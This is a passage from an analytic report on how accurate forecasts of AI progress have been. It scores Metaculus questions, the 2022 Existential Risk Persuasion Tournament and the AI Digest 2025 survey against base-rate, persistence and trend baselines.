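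The error of a point estimate, such as "the best score will be 70%", can be compared with a baseline's, but its calibration can't be checked because the forecaster hasn't said how sure she is. If a time horizon turns out to be 20 hours, forecasts of 10 and 40 hours are both wrong by a factor of two, but the first misses by 10 hours and the second by 20. Comparing logarithms is usually fairer for quantities that grow by doubling. If forecasters add ranges, such as 80% intervals, their calibration can be checked by counting how often outcomes fall inside. A full distribution can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

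Forecasts of dates are hard to score when the events have not happened yet. If someone predicted a milestone for 2024 and it has still not arrived in December 2026, her error is at least about two years, but nobody knows the full amount. Scoring only the milestones that have arrived makes forecasters who expected fast progress look better than they are. Among forecasts of events due by 2035, for example, the ones already settled are mostly those whose events happened early. A forecast that gives probabilities over several dates avoids this problem. If a forecaster gives "30% by 2025 and 60% by 2030", a scorer can mark the 2025 part now as a yes-or-no forecast, while the 2030 part must wait.

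Measurement error can also make a date wrong. If a horizon doubles every 131 days, mismeasuring it by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date it crosses a threshold by about five months (own calculation). For a measure that doubled every two years, the same error would shift the date by almost two and a half years.

Scenarios allow the least scoring. A scenario tells a connected story about how AI might develop, often without probabilities, and its author may offer it as one possibility among many. JWGFVR treats worded weather outlooks as forecasts that people can judge by eye or sort into categories. The nearest equivalent for a scenario is to break it into separate claims with dates. A scorer can mark each claim right or wrong, but the claims are far from independent, since later events in the story follow from earlier ones. The claims also can't show the author's calibration unless the author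 gave them probabilities when writing the scenario. If a scorer adds the probabilities later, the result partly measures the scorer's judgement.

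## Metaculus questions about AI

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events in politics, science and technology, and it holds one of the longest public records of forecasts about AI. It combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The community prediction is a median weighted towards recent forecasts. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to people with good records, then moves the result further from 50% to correct for common human biases.

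In *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, Metaculus (2023) scored both on all the AI questions it had settled by May 2023. These were 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts, and 88 questions about a quantity or date, with 13,683 forecasts.

| | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Skill | CRPS, 88 quantities and dates | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
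| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

The skill scores were calculated for this report from the other columns. The baseline is a 50% probability for every yes-or-no question and a uniform distribution over the allowed range for every quantity. All four skill scores are positive, but neither baseline uses any information about AI, or even about how often the answer to such questions is yes.

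### Scoring against the base rate

A forecaster who always states the base rate p gets a Brier score of p(1 − p). This equals the community's score of 0.207 if 29% or 71% of the questions resolve yes, and the Metaculus prediction's score of 0.182 if 24% or 76% do.

Metaculus did not report how many of the 64 questions resolved yes, so their skill against the base rate is unknown. It could be anywhere in this table (own calculation):

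| Share resolving yes | Base-rate Brier score | Community skill | Metaculus prediction skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 0.160 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| 27% or 73% | 0.197 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| 36% or 64% | 0.230 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

An earlier analysis does give the share for a set of questions that partly overlaps with the 64. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) looked at 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. He reversed three so that "yes" always meant faster progress, and used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Eleven of the 41 developments (27%) happened. Forecasting that base rate for every question would score 0.196, and the community scored 0.203, a skill of −0.03 (own calculation).

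That baseline has a small unfair advantage because it uses a frequency nobody knew at the time. Using the share of yes answers among the other 40 questions as each question's baseline gives a baseline score of 0.206 and a community skill of +0.02 (own calculation). With either baseline, the community did about as well as someone who knew only that roughly a quarter of predicted developments happen on time.

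This doesn't mean that the community knew nothing about individual questions. Dillon's figures imply that it gave an average probability of 54% to the developments that happened and 39% to those that did not. Its main problem was optimism about how many would happen, since its probabilities added up to 17.5 and only 11 did. Had it subtracted 16 percentage points from every forecast, its Brier score would have been about 0.178 and its skill 0.09. (These are own calculations from the 17.5, the 11, the actual score of 0.2027 and the 0.2032 that Dillon says perfectly calibrated forecasters would have expected.)

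Dillon estimated a 2.5% chance that 11 or fewer of the developments would occur if the community's probabilities were right and the questions were independent. He considered this weak evidence of bias, because a general slowdown in AI could delay many developments at once. The questions were also short, with a median length of 77 days.

### The "near chance" dispute

In March 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, in about ten years. In the discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), Guy Raveh wrote that such forecasts were no more reliable than chance. Gabriel Mukobi asked what "chance" meant, since a uniform spread over all future years would surely do worse. Raveh replied that he meant flipping a coin to decide whether AGI would arrive in one period or another.

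Nobody could test that claim because AGI had not arrived. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, cited scores on AI questions that had already resolved, though he did not think they justified ignoring the AGI forecasts. On Metaculus's track record page, the community had a Brier score of 0.237 in the category "Artificial intelligence", close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

Metaculus replied that this category was only a small part of the record. When it added questions from other categories, such as "AI and Machine Learning" and the series "Forecasting AI Progress", the score improved to 0.207. Grilo's figures cover 46 questions. If those were all among the 64 in the larger set, the other 18 must have scored about 0.13 (own calculation). The whole improvement would then come from these 18, either because the community forecast them much better or because they were easier.

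In the narrower category, about 36% of the yes-or-no questions had resolved yes, so a base-rate forecast would have scored 0.23, slightly better than the community prediction. The Metaculus prediction, which is weighted, scored 0.168 in the same category, a skill of about 0.28 (own calculation). "Near chance" therefore fairly described the community prediction in that category, but not the Metaculus prediction.

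Metaculus also argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on a question she gives a 30% chance. Metaculus simulated how such a forecaster would score on the 64 questions. Each run assumed that every question would resolve yes with a probability equal to the average community prediction, drew the 64 outcomes independently and computed the Brier score. Although this assumption makes the forecaster perfectly calibrated, she scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the many runs.

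The simulation shows that 0.207 is no evidence against good calibration. But well-calibrated forecasts can still have no skill, so Metaculus's further conclusion, that data consistent with perfect calibration can't show that the forecasts are near chance, does not follow.

Metaculus argued more convincingly that a forecaster who would be expected to score 0.25 is unlikely to score 0.207 by luck alone, though this depends on how many independent questions there were. If a calibrated forecaster typically says 30% or 70%, the standard error of her Brier score over 64 independent questions is about 0.023, and the community's lead of 0.043 over a constant 50% forecast is nearly twice that. If her scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, the 64 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.06, which is larger than the lead (own calculation).

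### What the reliability diagram can show

Metaculus also drew a reliability diagram for the 64 questions, with a 50% interval around the observed frequency in each bin. About half the intervals crossed the diagonal, as expected for a well-calibrated forecaster, since a 50% interval should miss the true value half the time.

But the diagram can't detect moderate miscalibration. If 64 questions are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has about six. If the true frequency in a bin is 50%, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and a 50% interval is about 27 points wide (own calculation). The optimism in Dillon's questions averaged 16 points, which could easily go unnoticed in such a diagram. Metaculus claimed only that it lacked the evidence to call the community poorly calibrated.

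*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) cites Metaculus's five-year record on yes-or-no questions about all topics, and presents it as reassuring that roughly half the observed frequencies lie within a 90% interval around the diagonal. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, about 90% of them should. The intervals are narrow because there are so many questions, so the calibration errors may still be too small to matter much in practice.

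### Questions about quantities and dates

The community's skill of 0.44 on the 88 other questions looks much better than its 0.17 on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus rescaled each question's allowed range to run from 0 to 1, so a CRPS of 0.096 equals the score of a single-number forecast that misses by about a tenth of the range. It then resampled the questions at random to see how much the score could vary, and found a less than 0.1% chance that the community would do as badly as the uniform baseline. Like the simulation, this resampling treats the questions as independent.

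A uniform forecast could be a weak baseline if question writers set needlessly wide ranges. On a scale from 0 to 1, its CRPS is 1/12 + (y − ½)², where y is the outcome, so it does best when outcomes fall near the middle. Its average score of 0.172 implies a mean squared distance from the middle of 0.089, close to the 0.083 expected if outcomes were spread evenly over the range (own calculation). A forecaster who knew only where outcomes tend to fall within Metaculus's ranges therefore could not have done much better than the uniform forecast.

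Someone who knew the latest value of each quantity probably could have. For example, the best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark, was 90.94% in both June 2021 and February 2023. Metaculus had predicted 91.85% for February 2023. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have done better there, and a trend baseline would have done better on some faster-moving benchmarks. Neither Metaculus nor its critics scored the forecasts against either baseline, so the 0.44 is best read as an upper limit on the skill a meteorologist would report.

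The Metaculus prediction did slightly worse than the community on these questions, although it did better on yes-or-no ones. One of the analysis's authors explained in the comments under Metaculus's post that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that the Metaculus prediction had increased this overconfidence by moving forecasts further towards the extremes.

Dillon had found the same overconfidence in an earlier sample. On 16 questions about quantities, only two outcomes fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecast, when half should have. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would have been 0.2% (own calculation). Progress was faster than expected on eight questions and slower on eight, so the forecasts were too narrow but not biased toward faster or slower progress.

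A tournament with prize money provides a larger sample. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the Metaculus prediction when each question closed to new forecasts. Thirty-one of the 69 outcomes, or 45%, fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, close to the ideal 50%. But 22 fell in the top or bottom tenth, where about 14 should have (own calculation), so the forecasts gave too little probability to extreme outcomes.

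Prieto also found that the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the 69 questions as a whole showed no bias. Some benchmark forecasts drifted towards the current record as months passed without a new one, and then a paper broke the record after the question closed. The largest errors on computing were about graphics cards, whose prices rose with pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

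Forecasters made similar errors about benchmarks in another contest. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for excellent forecasting records) both underestimated progress when the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked their forecasts from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, were the furthest off.

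Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" in the tournament. He used a logarithmic score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probability density the forecast gave the actual outcome and the density a uniform forecast would have given it. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all settled Metaculus questions about quantities and dates. The tournament forecasts therefore typically gave the outcome 1.6 times the density of a uniform forecast, compared with 4.5 times for all such questions (own calculation).

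About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform forecast. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus, commenting on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, pointed out that this is not as bad as it sounds. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats a uniform forecast only two times out of three, because the dice sometimes land on an unlikely total. He also thought it unfair to compare the AI questions with the rest of the site, because many AI questions had closed more than a year before they were settled, while forecasters on most other questions could keep updating until much nearer the outcome.

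### What time-averaging hides

Mühlbacher suggested using time-averaged scores instead, as Metaculus had in its own analysis. People can change their forecasts for as long as a question is open, and a time average counts each forecast in proportion to how long it stood. If a question opens at time t₀ and closes at t_c, and the forecast in force at time t is P_t, its score is

S = 1/(t_c − t₀) ∫ S(P_t, o) dt

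where o is the outcome and the integral runs from t₀ to t_c. If a first forecast stands for one month and a second for two, the first counts for a third of the score and the second for two thirds.

Averaging scores over time stops forecasters from getting a good score by waiting until the answer is obvious, but it mixes forecasts made long before the outcome with forecasts made just before it. Suppose an event happens at the end of a year. One forecaster says 50% for nine months and then 95%, and another says 57% all year. Their time-averaged Brier scores are 0.188 and 0.185. The scores barely differ, even though the first forecaster knew nothing until the last three months and the second knew a little from the start.

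Averaging over questions obscures the lead time further. A question open for two weeks counts as much as one open for two years, and a question may close on the day of the outcome or a year before it. The 0.207 therefore has no particular lead time, and readers can't use it to tell how far ahead the community had skill.

Grilo's comment under Leong's post does give scores by lead time for the "Artificial intelligence" category, as they stood in March 2023:

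| Time before the question was settled | Questions | Community Brier score | Metaculus prediction Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

The community's score gets worse with lead time, as expected, and six months ahead it is little better than a constant forecast of 50%. The Metaculus prediction, however, appears to improve with lead time, probably because each row covers different questions, since only long-running ones have a forecast from a year earlier. Grilo noted that across the whole site, long-running questions resolve yes less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. If two of the 13 questions in the last row resolved yes, the base rate would score 0.13 and the Metaculus prediction would have some skill. If only one did, the base rate would score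 0.07 and the prediction would have no skill (own calculation).

The tournament questions also leave it unclear whether accuracy falls with lead time. Prieto found no sign of a decline, but his 95% interval for the change in the logarithmic score runs from −0.002 to +0.002 per day. A loss of 0.002 per day would add up to about 1.1 over the 18 months between questions settled four months after closing and those settled 22 months after, which is more than the average score of 0.70 (own calculation). The data are therefore compatible with both no loss of skill and a complete loss.

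### The record since 2023

Metaculus does not appear to have published a newer score for AI questions alone. The nearest substitute is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which covers 568 yes-or-no questions on all topics settled from 2019 to 2025. The community's Brier score was 0.084, far better than the 0.207 on AI questions. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Spiro does not specify how long before the outcome the forecasts were made. In Grilo's figures for all topics, the score was 0.092 when questions were settled but 0.127 six months earlier.

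Spiro also reports that for 16 technology questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the community's probabilities were 25 percentage points too high on average, the same kind of optimism as in Dillon's sample. For eight settled afterwards, they were 8 points too low. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have corrected themselves, but the 8-point figure could easily be due to chance, because the average of eight such errors has a standard error of around 15 points (own calculation, assuming a standard deviation of 40 points).

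The AGI forecast that started the dispute has not been scored. In July 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median date of November 2030 and the middle half of the forecast distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036. The median has moved a few years closer since March 2023, but this does not show whether the earlier forecast was accurate.

Metaculus lets anyone download its forecast histories, so better answers about the settled questions are possible. Spiro used these histories to compare forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's release. For AI questions, a scorer could take the community's probability at 30, 90, 180 and 365 days before each question's deadline. The deadline is a better reference point than the settlement date, which forecasters can't know in advance. For example, a question about whether something will happen by December can resolve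 yes in March. Scoring the same questions at every lead time would remove the shifting sample that distorts Grilo's table. Base rates could come from questions settled before each forecast, and past values of each benchmark would provide the missing persistence and trend baselines.

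## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other threats to humanity. Some questions were about events two years ahead and others about events as late as 2100. The institute compared the tournament's forecasts with both persistence and a trend, which nobody has done for Metaculus's AI forecasts.

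*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The superforecasters had earned the title on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote up its main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. Because questions that run to 2100 will resolve too late to reward participants for accuracy, the long-range questions used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

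The organizers hoped to learn whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

The tournament's great advantage for verification is that the lead time of its forecasts is known, unlike that of Metaculus's time-averaged scores. All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so a question about the end of 2024 has a lead time of 26 months. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

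### Forecasters against two simple rules

The 38 questions used different units, such as dollars per kilogram and percentage of answers correct, so their raw errors can't be averaged. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives differences in accuracy as standard deviations. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th (own calculation, assuming a normal distribution). A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

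Distances of this kind rank forecasters against each other, but nobody can turn them into skill scores.

The institute also entered two algorithms. One forecast no change, which meteorologists call persistence, and the other extrapolated the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

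A median helps because people's errors partly cancel, but the errors cancel less when people copy each other. Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the arrival of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they heard better arguments or just because they copied each other, and copying would have made their median less useful.

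### Why the pooled result says little about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes the algorithms' success to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast gives anything unprecedented a 0% chance, so it scores perfectly as long as nothing unprecedented happens.

Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. There is a 60% chance that none happens, in which case the no-change forecast has a Brier score of 0 and a forecaster who correctly gave each event 5% has a score of 0.0025. Over many such tournaments she would win, averaging 0.0475 against 0.05, but she will probably lose any single one (own calculation). Failing to beat the no-change forecast on rare events over two years is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement.

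Pooling also combined fields in which the forecasters made opposite mistakes. They expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI:

| | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

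A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, does well when an expected boom doesn't happen, as with carbon capture, but badly on an AI benchmark whose record is rising fast. The institute's overall comparison averages over both situations, so a forecaster could have scored worse than persistence overall but much better than it on AI.

### The AI questions

Four of the questions with answers concerned the abilities of AI systems. Three were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests; MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened:

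| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the Olympiad forecasts are treated as answers to a yes-or-no question about whether AI would win gold by July 2025, the superforecasters get a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts get 0.84. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have given a first gold medal no chance and scored 1, the worst possible, so both groups did slightly better than persistence (own calculation).

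One event can't establish that the superforecasters were miscalibrated, even with a penalty of 0.95. Events that a calibrated forecaster considers 2.3% likely should happen about once in 43 times, and this could have been one of those times. Checking their calibration would take a few hundred such forecasts. A single event can still favour one forecaster over another, and the experts gave this outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

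The four questions together are more informative. For the benchmarks, the percentages are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since any exact score would be very unlikely. If a forecaster's distributions are well calibrated, that percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so it should average about 50. An average of 9.7% or 24.6% means progress was faster than expected, but how surprising this is depends on how closely the questions are related.

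The Olympiad question needs separate treatment because it asked for a date and entered the record only because progress was fast, so including it exaggerates the forecasters' caution. The next table gives the chance that a calibrated group would have an average as low as the one observed, with and without that question. It covers two extremes: independent questions, and questions whose answers all depend on one cause, such as the general pace of AI research (own calculation from the probabilities above):

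| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions, independent | 4% | 0.1% |
| Four questions, one common cause | 25% | 10% |
| Three benchmarks, independent | 12% | 0.8% |
| Three benchmarks, one common cause | 30% | 12% |

The questions' outcomes were probably related to some degree, but not all due to a single common cause. The superforecasters' caution is unlikely to be due to luck unless the questions were closely related, whereas the experts' results on the three benchmarks are consistent with good calibration.

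The experts may have done better because they understood AI. Another possibility is that people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology advances quickly. On the climate questions, the experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Few AI experts answered the two questions about the arrival of advanced AI that Hadshar tabulates. There were five answers to one and nine to the other, so one or two people could have moved the group's median. The institute has since begun to survey a panel of experts repeatedly.

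### Skill on MATH and MMLU

By a rough calculation from the published numbers, the AI experts clearly beat persistence on the MATH benchmark, even though they underestimated progress. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports their final forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 as a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. The no-change forecast was the record at the time, 50.3%. The experts gave the actual result a 21.4% chance, so it should lie between their median and their 95th percentile. If it was 95%, their median was off by 15 points and the no-change forecast by 44.7, which gives a skill of 0.66. Any lower result in that range gives a higher skill (own calculation).

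The trend was harder for the experts to beat. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the best MATH score in January 2021 as about 7%. Extending the rise from 7% to 50.3% in a straight line gives an impossible 122% by the end of 2024. Extending it on the logit scale gives 99%. The experts' median forecast of 80% was more accurate than 99% if the actual score was below about 89%. Interpolating between the experts' percentiles puts that score at roughly 87 to 90%, so the experts and the trend were about equally accurate (own calculation).

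But that trend comes from a single jump. On 29 June 2022, Google's language model Minerva raised the published record on MATH from 7% to 50%. The record had not changed since the benchmark appeared, so both baselines would have forecast 7% for 2024 if run the day before, while the logit trend would have forecast 99% if run the day after. When a record changes this abruptly, an algorithm's skill depends heavily on the day someone runs it.

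Minerva's result also surprised the superforecasters. In the tournament's first stage, where the median forecast was made around July, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have done better at that stage only because they had already heard about the result. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially by October, but they still gave the actual outcome only a 9.3% chance.

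MMLU scores rose more smoothly, so their trend is more trustworthy. Planned Obsolescence puts the best score at 44% in September 2020 and 68% in June 2022. Extending the line through these two scores on the logit scale gives 90% for the end of 2024. GPT-4 had already raised the record to 86.4% by June 2023, so the record at the end of 2024 must lie between 86.4% and 100%. Anywhere in that range, the trend forecast's error is at least 68% smaller than a no-change forecast's (own calculation). The superforecasters gave a 7.2% chance to a score as high as the one achieved, so their median forecast was probably well below it and less accurate than the trend forecast.

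The available figures for QuALITY include neither the groups' medians nor the earlier record, and the Olympiad gold has no trend to extend because no AI had ever won one. The evidence on AI therefore consists of one forecast that beat persistence and roughly tied with a trend, and another that probably lost to a trend. That is too little for an overall skill score, but it shows that the pooled finding against persistence need not hold for AI.

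### Why forecasters departed from the trend

The teams knew about trends, and their written arguments show why many chose not to follow them. One question asked how much less computation it would take by 2024 to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a system from 2012. The computation needed had already fallen 44-fold in seven years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes one team that calculated that the trend implied a 382-fold improvement by 2024, and another that objected that such rates "usually revert to the mean". A third pointed out that nobody seemed to be submitting new results to the leaderboard.

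The past rate was 0.23 powers of ten a year (own calculation). For 2024 to 2030, the superforecasters' 5th to 95th percentile forecasts implied a rate of 0.09 to 0.20, and the experts' implied 0.15 to 0.23. Even at the optimistic end, neither group forecast an acceleration.

The forecasts of spending on computation for the largest AI experiment show that both ignoring a trend and trusting one can lead to errors. The median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, about a third of whom worked in fields other than AI and existential risk. Epoch, an AI research group, estimated that a large training run already cost $60 million in 2023. If so, the superforecasters' median was too low more than a year before the deadline. Some teams had in effect argued for a persistence forecast, saying that costs had been stuck at around $10 million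 for years.

Yet one team noted that an older trend, extended from 2018, would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budgets of the largest companies. A trend algorithm fitted to that period would have missed by far more than the superforecasters did. The teams had to judge whether growth had paused or levelled off, and they mostly expected that it had levelled off. For 2030, both groups expected the largest training run to cost only about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence called that a massive underestimate and predicted a run of over $1 billion by 2025.

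### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. If the most accurate participants had consistently worried more or less about AI than the others, that would have been a reason to favor their view. The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

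The test could easily have missed a modest relationship. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation had to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. Luck in the accuracy scores also pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in those scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.14 (own calculation).

The mixture of subjects also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of how well a forecaster understood AI. Someone who expected rapid change in every technology would have scored well on the AI benchmarks and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture, finishing near the middle. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but four closely related questions are too few to rank people by. The lack of a correlation therefore doesn't settle whose view of AI in 2100 deserves more trust.

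More questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he has not (own calculation).

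## One-year forecasts: the AI Digest survey and the State of AI Report

AI Digest, a website of explainers and demos about AI, ran a survey around the end of 2024 on where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with predictions for the next twelve months. The survey asked mostly for numbers, which a scorer can compare with naive baselines. The report makes yes-or-no predictions without probabilities, which are much harder to score.

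### The survey and the people who answered it

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, which gives a lead time of 11 to 13 months. It had 421 respondents after filtering, and every question was optional. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark, four asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of a particular risk, and the last two asked about AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. Respondents could see recent values for each quantity.

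Most respondents came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the forecasting group AI Futures Project, 73% said they had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These respondents did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected such machines later. Their average score was slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The comparison therefore gives little evidence that expecting rapid progress helped respondents score well in 2025, a year when AI advanced quickly.

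### Skill against persistence

RE-Bench sets seven open-ended machine learning problems. A score of 0 matches the code supplied at the start, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The other four benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. The forecast in the table is the median of all respondents' median forecasts:

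| | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | Persistence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 |

The last two columns, and the skill scores below, are own calculations from the others. On the four percentage benchmarks the median missed by (7.1 + 20.0 + 12.6 + 0.7)/4 = 10.1 points on average, and persistence missed by (25.9 + 47.0 + 48.1 + 38.7)/4 = 39.9. The skill is therefore

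1 − 10.1/39.9 = 0.75

The respondents' error was a quarter as large as that of a forecast of no change. RE-Bench uses different units, so it has a separate skill score of 1 − 0.03/0.53 = 0.94.

The starting values were going out of date while the survey was open. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, with reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. If the persistence forecast starts from those scores, its average error falls to 30.3 points and the median forecast's skill falls to 0.67.

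Neither set of starting values is quite right. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts and their rules allowed only one. The record under those rules rose from 55% to 62% in December. They later learned that a US government institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45% on Cybench, ten points above the figure they had given respondents. The skill is again 0.67 with starting values of 62% for SWE-bench Verified, 45% for Cybench and 24% for FrontierMath.

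The outdated Cybench figure may also explain part of the largest miss. The median forecast had the score rising from 35% to 62%, which triples the odds of solving a task. Tripling the odds from 45% instead would have given 71%, about half as far from the outcome (own calculation). Epoch AI read respondents' explanations and suggests two other causes, that some people didn't extrapolate the trend and that many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

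### A lucky median

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but largely because two groups of respondents made opposite errors. Epoch AI reports that the median was around 30 points too low before o3's announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards. The pooled median fell between the two, so a different mix of early and late answers would have moved it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the sizes of the two groups on the survey's leaderboard as 138 and 275.

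Each group should be scored against the baseline available when it answered. The early group missed by 30 points, while a persistence forecast of 2% missed by 38.7, so the group's skill was about 0.2. The later group missed by 10 points, while a persistence forecast of 24% missed by 16.7, giving a skill of about 0.4. Both are far below the pooled median's skill of 0.98 measured from the original starting value. If the pooled median had missed FrontierMath by 10 points, its skill over the four benchmarks, measured from o3's scores, would have been 0.59 instead of 0.67 (own calculations).

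Some of the outcomes are uncertain too. The RE-Bench result, from Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks, and newer, untested models might have scored higher. Planned Obsolescence notes that the Cybench result was 32 out of 39 tasks, because Anthropic had reimplemented all but one of the original 40. OSWorld is even less stable, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data. Epoch AI first recorded the year-end score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

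### Skill against a trend

All five scores were rising before the survey, so a trend baseline is a fairer test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, provides one for three of the scores by extrapolating the performance of leading models to January 2026. It forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified, 66% on Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench for systems that developers had worked hard to get the best performance from. The paper came out about a month after the survey closed, which gave it a slight advantage.

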